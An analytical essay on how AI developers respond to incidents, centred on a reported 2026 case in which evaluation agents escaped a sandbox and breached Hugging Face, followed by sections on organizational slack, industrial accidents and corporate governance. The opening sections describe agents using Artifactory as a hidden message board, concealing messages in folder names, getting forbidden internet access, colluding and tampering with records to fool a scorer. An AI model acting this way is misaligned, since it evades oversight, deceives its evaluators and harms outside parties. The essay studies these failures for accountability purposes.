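OpenAI's sealed-off agents could download software packages through Artifactory, a program the company ran inside its research network. On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database it could not reach, and it left a note in Artifactory asking whether another agent had the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began replying. By 26 May, agents had also tricked Artifactory into fetching pages from the internet for them. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Sabin (2026) wrote that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". The table lists the main signs, taken from OpenAI's own account.

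| Date | What staff or tools picked up | How staff treated it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | One internal team saw it; OpenAI has not said whom it told | Training and testing went on |
| 27 June | A scan of the research network for open connections | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run could continue |
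| 4–5 July | An Artifactory outage, then signs that someone had taken administrator control | A security incident | Engineers rebuilt Artifactory; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual use of Artifactory credentials | A security alert, which staff then linked to ExploitGym | Staff stopped the runs and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 27 June came closest to stopping the attack. Responders knew that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way to move through the network. They may have let the run continue because ExploitGym is a hacking test, and staff would expect it to produce traffic that looks like hacking.

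Outsiders do not know how many similar alerts the on-call staff had checked and rightly dismissed that month. Judging their decision only by what happened in July repeats the mistake made in the O-ring discussion, where participants looked at the flights with O-ring damage and ignored the rest. OpenAI seems undecided about whether it should have acted sooner. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in the summary it published the same day.

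By 5 July responders had much stronger evidence. They had found an administrator account that nobody had authorized and add-ons that let the agents run commands inside Artifactory. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flawed routes. On 6 July they reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

But according to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not understand that the agents had been talking to one another, or what it meant. One team had seen the message board in May, and other responders had seen it eight days earlier. This is structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense, because the people deciding whether to resume lacked information that others in the company had.

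Normalization of deviance fits less well. NASA came to accept a damaged joint over more than four years and a series of formal reviews, whereas only six weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to resume testing. OpenAI has published nothing that shows a review declaring agent message boards acceptable. However, it does describe cheating on tests as a long-standing problem in every leading model, and people who see cheating every week may stop treating a new form of it as unusual.

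### What the security label left unrepaired

The work of 5 and 6 July was a quick and sensible security repair, but it failed within two days. The rebuilt Artifactory came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents regained internet access by a different route at 00:06 on 8 July. That afternoon they also had a new message board, with messages hidden in folder names.

Security staff had found and closed the hole. They had no particular reason to ask why the agents kept looking for holes, though that behavior was most of the remaining problem. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents stuck on them rarely gave up, and those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the board.

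Training had made this worse. In one exercise, an agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, so training strengthened the habit. OpenAI later reviewed the records of one training run behind the main attacking model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on. Some of the agents that built the July message board ran on a model trained while the first board was in use. Clearing Artifactory had deleted the messages but had not changed what the model had learned.

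If OpenAI had instead classed the July outage as an alignment failure, researchers who study model behaviour would have joined the response. They could have removed the impossible tasks from the test or read the agents' reasoning before letting the runs restart. OpenAI's automated monitors of that reasoning were not running on these evaluations. The different label might well not have prevented the break-in. Alignment researchers often see models cheat, and they might have classed this as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers did not intend, and investigated no further. But they would have examined the agents' behaviour, which the security team did not.

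OpenAI filed its first public notice of the break-in under "Security" and called the event a "security incident". In September, OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had at first understood the break-in "primarily as a security issue" but now attributed it to models that turned to misaligned strategies when tasks were hard.

The new category changed what OpenAI counted. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that a broader review of its models' online activity led OpenAI to notify dozens of outside parties. Some cases were ordinary break-ins. Others were what OpenAI now calls "agent spam", in which agents post material on other people's websites that the owners may have to clean up. A security team could reasonably ignore agent spam because it involves no break-in, but the first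 message board began the same way, when an agent left a note where it shouldn't have.

### The dispute over "rogue" agents

Calling the incident misalignment can obscure OpenAI's responsibility for it, according to people who want to hold the company accountable. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Erie Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue that models have no intentions of their own and that their outputs follow from decisions people made. They count 64 days from the first sighting in May to the shutdown of the last copy of the model on 29 July, and describe what happened in between as a series of ordinary operational failures. They warn that an inquiry that starts by asking why the agents behaved as they did may end up supplying the company's defence.

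California makes the same argument in its November 2026 lawsuit. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and "ignored or missed" signs that they had got out. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

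Parts of this argument are overstated. Nguyen and colleagues associate the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages with the alert of 27 June, but those figures describe the second message board, between 8 and 13 July. The mistake makes the June warning look far more obvious than it was. The term "foreseeable" is also too broad. OpenAI could foresee that agents would try to escape, because they had done so twice, but it was harder to predict that hundreds of them would organize to attack another company.

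Studying the agents also has practical value, because an engineer who knew only that the sandbox had a hole would probably do what OpenAI did on 5 July. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls the episode a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its makers did not intend. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by METR and Redwood investigators, looked at 533 agents active on the message board during the attack and found that over 90 percent quickly joined in. The agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help their "peers" cheat. At least 20 percent of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions to fool the automatic scorer.

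One of OpenAI's findings supports both sides. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacks surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. So the behaviour is real, and it varies with conditions that researchers can measure. People at OpenAI chose the conditions present during the incident when they decided to run the test without the usual protections to see the models' full ability.

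"Rogue" is a poor word for the agents because it implies that nobody could have stopped them, when staff who knew about the run had decided to let it continue. "Misaligned" is more useful as long as it leads someone to fix the training and the impossible tasks, and it becomes an excuse only if the inquiry stops at the label.

The independent part of the inquiry has so far largely left out OpenAI's own response, which the METR and Redwood study did not cover. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) credits the company for inviting outsiders at all, but objects that it chose the investigators and decided what they saw. Three people had six days on site and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to get through the transcripts.

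## Spare money, compute and time

Outside investigators spent six days on site at OpenAI, a short visit for such a well-funded company. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March 2026, according to the news site Asianet Newsable. It could have paid for a longer inquiry and for monitoring of the evaluation that went wrong. A company's spare money, compute and time limit how it can respond to a failure, but studies of factories, airlines and oil companies suggest that they are a much poorer guide to how it will respond.

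### Three kinds of slack

The standard definition of organizational slack comes from Richard Cyert and James March's *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), which treats a firm as a coalition of people, such as managers, workers and shareholders, who each need a certain return to stay in it. Slack is the difference between what the firm has and the "payments required to maintain the coalition". In 1981 L. J. Bourgeois described slack as a cushion of "actual or potential resources" that lets an organization adjust to pressure or change its strategy. *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning* (Suzuki, 2013) quotes both definitions. Bourgeois's suits AI developers better because it includes money that a company could raise but hasn't yet.

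Researchers usually divide slack into three kinds, each with its own accounting measure. *Industry Influences On Organizational Slack* (Marlin, 2014) calculated these measures for 353 American manufacturers in 2010. The table gives the averages for two industries.

| Kind of slack | What it is | Usual measure | Food makers | Electronics makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | Cash and other resources that nobody has committed | Current assets divided by current liabilities | 1.9 | 3.8 |
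| Recoverable | Spare resources tied up in operations, such as extra staff | Selling, general and administrative costs divided by sales | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| Potential | Capacity to borrow or raise funds | Debt divided by equity (lower means more slack) | 1.04 | 0.34 |

These measures fit AI developers badly. The ratio for recoverable slack counts overhead as surplus, and overhead often includes safety staff, so a manager who cuts it to save money may cut the people who prevent accidents. Marlin also counts research spending as recoverable slack, which would make a frontier developer appear to have a lot of spare resources when research is most of what it does.

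Debt is a poor measure of potential slack in a company that funds itself by selling shares. Its slack depends on whether investors, or a parent company, will keep funding it. They may stop after an accident, as General Motors did with the robotaxis of its self-driving car subsidiary, Cruise.

### Paying for reform and putting it off

A company with slack can fund projects it would refuse if money were tight. Cyert and March noticed that a group inside the firm usually pushes for such projects. A safety team's proposals often depend on slack because the cost is immediate and the benefit is an accident that doesn't happen. After a failure, slack also lets a company pause work while still paying its staff.

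But a company with large reserves can also pay the fine and cover the lost sales without finding out what went wrong. Cyert and March expected firms to look for solutions when results fell short of a target. Suzuki argues that slack, or spare resources, makes shortfalls smaller and rarer, so firms put less effort into that search. The sociologist James Thompson argued in 1967 that slack lets an organization leave its technical core unchanged, which for an AI developer means model training.

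Nohria and Gulati (1996), in *Is slack good or bad for innovation?*, found that slack can help and hurt innovation at the same time. They surveyed managers in 264 departments of two multinational companies, asking how badly output would suffer if the department lost a tenth of its staff time or budget. Departments with a middling amount of slack innovated most. Their explanation is that people with more slack try more things but become less strict about which projects they keep. Their follow-up paper, *What is the optimum amount of organizational slack?* (1997), linked too much slack to complacency and lax controls.

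The evidence for this well-known finding is mixed. Suzuki lists studies in which slack raises risk-taking and innovation, studies in which it lowers them, and one that found a U-shaped relationship rather than an inverted U. It is also unclear how far these results apply to safety. Safeguards depend mostly on people applying them every day, and lax controls would harm that more than they would harm the experiments that new products need.

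### Money and accidents

Several researchers have tested more directly whether firms that are short of money have more accidents. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched US government injury records for 2002 to 2009 from 25,380 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 firms that owned them. They compared each workplace with itself over time. When the owner's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), the injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6 percent of the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work rose slightly more. Debt predicted injuries for about two years. Earlier injuries were not linked to later debt, so the accidents probably had not caused the borrowing.

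Bad management could still cause both debt and injuries. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed the cash of some firms and not others:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent.
- In 2007 and 2008 lenders stopped lending, which hurt firms whose debts happened to fall due.
- Swings in the oil price changed how much oil companies could spend on their other businesses.

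In all three tests, workplaces became safer when the owner had more money and more dangerous when it had less. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow cuts injuries by 8 to 12 percent. Each test has weaknesses. Firms with debts falling due already differed from the others before the crisis, and the oil test rests on 19 oil companies. But any other explanation would have to account for the same result in all three tests.

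The effect was strongest in firms that already had a lot of debt. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries than other firms, but Cohn and Wardlaw found no evidence that a workplace became safer as its owner's cash holdings grew. Money seems to matter most to companies that are short of it, so more of it may do little for a rich company.

Pressure to hit a target can have a similar effect in a company that is not poor. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel report that firms that met or barely beat analysts' profit forecasts had injury rates about 12 percent higher than other firms. Their rates were also higher than those of firms that missed the forecast, according to *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (MEC&F Expert Engineers, 2017), which puts the sample at 868 firms.

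Caskey and Ozel found signs that pressure to meet earnings forecasts raises injury rates in two ways, through cuts to optional spending and through a faster or longer working day. The link was weaker where workers had strong unions, where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and where firms depended on government contracts. In all three settings, managers have a reason to protect safety while they try to meet forecasts.

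In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents the next year, or about 3.2 per million departures instead of 3.4. The link was strongest among small airlines, and large ones showed no clear effect. Rose suggested that the largest airlines may have had easier access to money, or that regulators may have given them less opportunity to cut back on safety. Frontier developers resemble the large airlines in their access to money, but no regulator inspects them as closely.

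Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University studied 133 airlines and 915 accidents from 1990 to 2007. Accidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit goal, according to BYU. For every 10 percent by which results fell short of the goal or exceeded it, the chance of an accident was 7 percent lower. This could explain why earlier studies disagreed, because fitting a straight line to data that peaks in the middle can produce either an upward or a downward slope.

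All of this research concerns what causes accidents rather than how companies respond to them. Cohn and Wardlaw do mention one response, by the aluminium company Alcoa, which spent $4 million on safety at a single plant in 1988 after three fatal accidents there. Exxon and BP offer a fuller comparison, since both could pay for almost any reform they wanted.

### Exxon and BP

On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Exxon had made a profit of $5.3 billion the year before. It spent about $2 billion on the clean-up, and in 1991 it agreed to pay about $1 billion more to settle claims by the state and federal governments.

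In 1992 Exxon introduced its Operations Integrity Management System, a set of eleven requirements that apply to every site. They cover areas such as risk assessment, contractors, changes to equipment and the investigation of near misses. Managers assess their own sites, and teams from elsewhere in the company check the results.

The system seems to have worked even when a lot of money was at stake. In 2006, 17 years after the spill, Exxon gave up on Blackbeard West, an extremely deep well in the Gulf of Mexico, because its drillers doubted they could control the pressure. It had already spent more than $180 million on the well. Another company, McMoRan, later drilled the same well deeper without a blowout, so Exxon may have been too cautious.

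Exxon's system did not prevent every disaster. In September 1998 an explosion at the company's gas plant in Longford, Australia, killed two workers and cut off gas to most of the state of Victoria for about two weeks. An internal review had given the system good marks about six months before the explosion. A royal commission found that the company had never carried out a hazard study it had planned for the plant, and that the system's manuals were repetitive and hard to follow.

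On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. BP made a profit of about $22 billion that year. Yet the US Chemical Safety Board found that BP had ordered a 25 percent cut in the refinery's fixed costs in 1999 and had set a target of another 25 percent for 2005, while much of the equipment was in disrepair. Cohn and Wardlaw cite Texas City as a case of cost-cutting that ended in catastrophe, but it is an odd example of a financing constraint because BP could easily have paid for the repairs.

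BP promised $1 billion for the refinery and appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel reported in 2007 that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe. The studies above should be read with caution for the same reason, since they count mostly everyday injuries, which can fall while the risk of an explosion grows. Tony Hayward, who became chief executive that year, promised to focus on safety "like a laser". In 2009 regulators proposed a record fine of $87 million, most of it for hazards at Texas City that BP had agreed to fix but had not.

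On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out under the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The well was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. A national commission concluded that many of the decisions by BP and its contractors that raised the risk had also saved them time and money. On the morning of the blowout, BP had sent home a crew that was on hand to test the cement in the well, which congressional investigators estimated would have cost about $128,000.

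Exxon and BP may have responded differently partly because their accidents cost them different amounts relative to their wealth. Total wealth alone cannot explain the difference. The clean-up and settlements after the Valdez spill cost Exxon about seven months' profit, while the $1.6 billion BP set aside for the victims of Texas City was less than one month's profit. BP could absorb its accident much more easily, as we would expect if slack cushions a company against shocks. But the two accidents were 16 years apart and differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

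Where the money was within the company also mattered. BP had billions at headquarters, but the managers at Texas City had to cut their budget and the team at Macondo was behind schedule on its well. An AI developer can likewise be rich while the people who run an evaluation are short of staff, chips or time. The safety team's budget, or a list of the requests for staff or compute that managers turned down, might show such a shortage, but the company's accounts would not.

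Spare resources don't determine what a company chooses to repair. Among the San Francisco hospitals, ideology and strategy predicted responses better than spare resources did. Some of the most important reforms also cost very little. Giving someone the authority to stop a training run costs nothing until that person uses it, but a company may resist it more than a large expense.

### How much developers can spend

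By ordinary accounting, OpenAI looks poor. It took in $13.07 billion in 2025 and lost about $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), while Asianet Newsable put the loss at $39 billion. In December 2026 it was on track to burn $45 billion in cash that year, well above forecasts, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion for its operating loss in a single quarter.

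OpenAI can spend freely because investors cover its losses. It had roughly $40 billion in cash at the end of 2025, according to The Decoder. Adding the $122 billion it raised in March and subtracting two years of expected spending leaves about $77 billion at the end of 2027. This is a rough upper estimate, since investors may pay in stages and the spending forecasts have already proved too low once.

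Whether that $77 billion counts as slack depends on which spending OpenAI treats as necessary. The company told investors in February that it would spend about $600 billion on compute, and a presentation in July put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). OpenAI has nothing to spare if it follows those plans, but it would have a great deal to spare if it only kept running the products it already sells. Much of its slack therefore exists only if its leaders are willing to grow more slowly.

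OpenAI's ability to raise more money may also be shrinking. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) reports secondhand that the company has lowered its fundraising target to $20 billion.

OpenAI's competitors have money too. Anthropic expected an operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter of 2026, and investors valued it at $965 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, lost $4.94 billion in 2025 but raised $75 billion when it listed its shares in June 2026. Any of the three companies could pay for a billion-dollar reform, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain any differences in how they respond to their next incidents.

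Targets are a more likely source of trouble. A company that depends on investors' money has to keep giving them a reason to invest, such as a revenue figure or a new model. These targets could put pressure on its staff much as analysts' forecasts do in the firms Caskey and Ozel studied. If so, the riskiest period for a developer would be the weeks when it is close to a launch or a funding round. Nobody has tested this on AI developers, and they have had too few serious incidents for a test to be very informative yet.

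### The price of monitoring

OpenAI's wider monitoring is the reform with the clearest resource estimate. OpenAI estimates that it requires compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than training it. Some reports mistook the figure for a share of all the company's computing. Constantin (2026), for example, called it "a fifth of the machine" in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

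The real share is smaller, because the rules announced in August covered only certain work in which OpenAI's most capable models use tools. They did not apply to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. To find monitoring's share of total compute, multiply the 20 percent by the share of total compute that goes to monitored inference. OpenAI has not published that second number. If it were 30 percent, the cost would be:

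0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, or 6 percent of the total.

Monitoring would use 2 percent of OpenAI's compute if 10 percent of its compute were being monitored, and 12 percent if 60 percent were. The maximum at this rate is one sixth, which OpenAI would reach if it did nothing except run models and monitor all of them, since every 100 units of inference would need 20 units of monitoring. The 20 percent rate is an average, and OpenAI says the amount varies a lot between workloads.

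The Decoder reported that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026. Six percent of that is about $1.9 billion, or 4 percent of the cash OpenAI expected to burn that year. OpenAI can afford this, but the sum is large enough that someone will want to reduce it.

Compute is a tighter limit than cash. A company can't buy a working data centre in a week, so in the short run any chip used to run a monitor can't be used to train or serve a model. OpenAI adopted the new monitoring while its largest reinforcement learning run was on hold, which may have left chips free. Compute for monitoring will be scarcer once the largest runs are going at full speed.

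Engineers' time was also scarce. OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It chose to move safety and alignment work to the safer systems first, which is better evidence of its priorities than how much it spent.

The bill has probably grown since then. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it extended monitoring to all customer use of the model with tools, "with significant compute cost", according to the document it published with the model. The cost now rises with sales. Engineers may find ways to monitor just as well for less money. But a company could also save money by running weaker monitors or checking less, and an outsider who saw only the spending could not tell which had happened.

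OpenAI left the monitors off during the ExploitGym runs in July because it did not think the runs needed them, not because it lacked the money. Before the incident, it had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, such as its main training runs. Constantin reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do.

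### A lead as spare time

A developer that is ahead of its rivals has spare time. If its best model is three months ahead of the next company's, it can pause for up to three months without falling behind. A two-week pause would use about 15 percent of that lead. Estimates of the gaps between developers depend on how they are measured, and no company knows its own lead exactly, because its rivals have models they have not released.

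A developer's lead shrinks whenever a rival speeds up, whether or not the developer has used it, so it cannot be saved for later like cash. But a pause that covers only part of the work, as OpenAI's did, sets a developer back less than its length suggests.

A lead can also make a company less likely to change after an incident. A developer in front has time to stop and look for the cause, but it can just as easily take its position as proof that its methods are sound. A developer about to lose its lead is like the airlines Madsen studied, close to a goal and tempted to take risks to reach it.

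Schedules can also have slack. The team at Macondo had already missed its target date. OpenAI had not announced a release date for Astra before the incident, so it could delay the model without publicly breaking a promise. A developer can leave itself time to deal with an incident by not announcing launch dates, and it can set aside engineers and compute in advance.

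## Founding beliefs and who controls the company

What a developer's people think the company is for partly determines whether it spends its spare money and time on safety after an incident. Written rules never cover every emergency, so staff sometimes have to judge for themselves whether they are looking at a failure, what they may sacrifice to deal with it, and whose orders to follow. If an engineer sees an agent escape a test environment at a company that admires fast learning from mistakes, the engineer might log the escape as a useful result and let the run finish. The same engineer would be readier to stop the run, and would expect managers to approve, at a company whose staff joined because they feared losing control of AI.

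In the companion paper to the 1982 strike study, Meyer found ideology in the stories hospital staff told, the language they used and the ceremonies they held. Hospitals with harmonious ideologies tended to have simple structures, while those with discordant ideologies tended to have elaborate ones. A plausible reason is that people who already agree need fewer written rules to work together.

Pacific fits this view poorly. Its shared values were harmony and paternalism, yet its chief executive laid off many employees. A leader with other plans can evidently override shared values, at least when people believe the company is close to ruin.

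### How founding beliefs last and fade

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965) that organizations keep features from the period of their founding for decades. He gave three possible reasons: the feature may still work best, tradition and vested interests may protect it, or the organization may have no better rival. The third reason hardly applies to frontier developers, so a founding belief that costs them money needs strong support from the first two.

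Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed the later research in *Imprinting* (2013). They define imprinting as a process in which an organization takes on features of its surroundings during a short sensitive period and keeps them after the surroundings change. Founding is the best-known sensitive period, but later upheavals can create others. New imprints can form on top of old ones without erasing them, and an imprint can also fade or come to serve a purpose nobody intended. If Marquis and Tilcsik are right, a serious incident could leave a developer with a new belief as well as test its old ones.

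Dropping a founding belief can harm a company. *Labor Pains* (2001), by James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton, studied young technology companies in Silicon Valley. It found that more employees quit when leaders changed the company's original model of how to hire, manage and keep people, and that performance then suffered. Those who left were mostly long-serving staff, which suggested that they had become disenchanted.

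### Tylenol and its sequel

Johnson & Johnson is the standard example of a company that relied on its beliefs to get through a crisis. Robert Wood Johnson, a member of the founding family, wrote the company's credo in 1943. The credo puts the people who use the company's products first and shareholders last.

At the end of September 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Extra-Strength Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. Johnson & Johnson first recalled two production lots, about 264,000 bottles. On 5 October, after another poisoning in California, it recalled all 31 million bottles in the country, worth more than $100 million at retail. Tylenol's share of the painkiller market fell from about 37 percent to 7 percent. The company brought the capsules back in packaging with three seals, and within a year the share had recovered to about 30 percent.

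The chief executive, James Burke, credited the credo. His explanation has some merit, because he had spent part of the 1970s asking managers whether they still believed in the credo or wanted to take it off the wall. Managers who had recently argued over the text were more likely to use it under pressure than managers who had only seen it on the wall.

But the circumstances also made the recall easier. The killer had tampered with the bottles after they left the factory, so the company had no fault to admit. The deaths led the national news, and frightened customers had already stopped buying. The $100 million was less than 2 percent of annual sales.

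Johnson & Johnson also fixed only part of the problem at first. It improved the seals but kept selling capsules, which are easy to open and refill. The company stopped selling non-prescription medicines in capsules only after a woman in New York State died from another poisoned Tylenol capsule in February 1986.

Johnson & Johnson still displayed its credo when its subsidiary McNeil had problems at its factories. In 2009 McNeil hired contractors to buy up faulty Motrin tablets from shops, and told them to act like ordinary customers and not mention a recall. In January 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration rebuked the company for investigating too slowly after customers complained that Tylenol smelled musty. That April, McNeil recalled about 136 million bottles of children's medicines and closed the factory that made them. In 2015 it pleaded guilty to a federal charge over contaminated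 medicines and paid $25 million.

Johnson & Johnson's credo may have helped during the 1982 Tylenol recall, but it can't have been enough on its own, since it did not prevent the company's subsidiary McNeil from quietly buying up Motrin in 2009. The later failures were internal and came to light slowly, and no outsider was to blame. An AI developer whose model breaks into another company is in much the same position as McNeil in 2009, so the Tylenol recall is a poor guide to how the developer's founding beliefs will affect its response.

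A company with a reputation for responsibility can also lose more by admitting a defect. In *The Liability of Good Reputation* (2006), Mooweon Rhee and Pamela Haunschild studied car recalls in the United States between 1975 and 1999. Car makers with good reputations lost more market share after a recall, which fits the prediction that a good name makes customers' disappointment worse. Such companies have more reason to prevent defects, but also more reason to keep quiet about the ones they find. If AI customers behave like car buyers, this applies most strongly to Anthropic, which presents itself as the careful developer.

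### OpenAI's charter and its habits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its 2018 charter says its primary duty is to humanity. The charter also makes the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

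The promise leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is, so OpenAI would never have to stop if it believed its rivals were reckless. The promise applies only when a rival makes progress, so no failure of OpenAI's own, including the Hugging Face break-in, can trigger it.

OpenAI's everyday beliefs about failure may have influenced its staff more than its charter did. David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). After resigning, he wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, which it calls iterative deployment. The company releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee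 Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces from TechCrunch. He added that the failures were getting bigger as the systems became more capable.

Iterative deployment makes single-loop learning a company policy. It makes staff good at fixing faults quickly, and it has worked well for products whose faults do little harm. But people who expect periodic failures have little reason to treat any one of them as a sign that the method is wrong. This could help explain why some OpenAI staff saw agents misbehaving in May and let training continue, although no published evidence shows what they were thinking.

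### Who could order a halt

The chief executive of any developer can stop a training run, but a halt is harder if the chief executive opposes it. The table shows who, if anyone, at each of three companies has the formal power to impose such a halt, based on OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring and Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public.

| Developer | Who could order a halt over the chief executive's objection | Who chooses them |
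|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board; for a release, also the Safety and Security Committee | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | The board | A trust elects the majority; the founders' share decides the rest |
| Microsoft | The board | Shareholders, with one vote per share |

OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The foundation owned about 26 percent of it after the restructuring. Under OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the foundation's safety committee can require safeguards, including halting a model's release. It is unclear how much this power would have helped in July 2026, because one of the two models in the attack was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

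OpenAI's board has also once been unable to enforce a decision it had the formal power to make. On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. Any future board that wants to halt a training run against the wishes of management and staff will remember how that dismissal ended.

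Anthropic set up a more elaborate system. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) commits the company to building and running advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors must balance this public purpose against the financial interests of shareholders and the interests of people the company affects. This duty would permit a costly halt but does not require one.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The election of the other directors depends on a single share that the seven co-founders hold together, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9 percent, no matter how many shares they buy. According to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), if most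 of the founders can't agree, their share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public vote. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

Investors therefore can't vote out the board for pausing a product or for refusing to pause one, so the company's caution depends on the directors this arrangement protects. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He regards the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current members are a health charity executive, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They could replace directors who kept making reckless decisions, but that is a slow way to stop a dangerous run.

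Microsoft has put its beliefs into rules for its models rather than into its corporate structure, which is ordinary. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A rule like that addresses quite directly what went wrong in ExploitGym. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to start using a revised version to guide development only in 2027.

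### A mission that supports both stopping and racing

The leaders of a company founded to make AI safe have a reason to stop when something goes wrong, but the founding purpose can also give them a reason to keep going. They may believe that somebody will build very powerful AI in any case, and that their company is more careful than its rivals. It would follow that the world is safer with their company in front, and that a halt that lets a rival overtake it makes the world more dangerous.

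In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh describes how this reasoning affected Anthropic. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, led an internal research infrastructure team and quit in the late summer of 2026. By Zarkesh's account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should work on making models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to believe it was desirable to push towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. Along the way it dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

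The imprint of Anthropic's founding ideology has partly faded. Its staff still believe that people who understand the danger should be the ones building AI, but the restraint that once went with this belief, and that hurt the company's market position, has weakened.

Zarkesh's sharpest point is that people at Anthropic have a motive to think badly of competitors, because the company's case for staying ahead is stronger the worse those competitors look. Becoming less cynical about OpenAI would make Anthropic's people less comfortable with their own work. Anthropic may still be right about its competitors, but its low opinion of them is weaker evidence than the same opinion from someone without that motive.

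An incident at a company should weaken its claim to be safer than others, because it is evidence that the company is less careful than it believed. But anyone attached to the mission can reply that a rival would have handled the incident worse, and nobody can test that. The belief becomes dangerous when no failure would count against it. Leaders could guard against this by deciding in advance which events at their own company would make them give up the claim.

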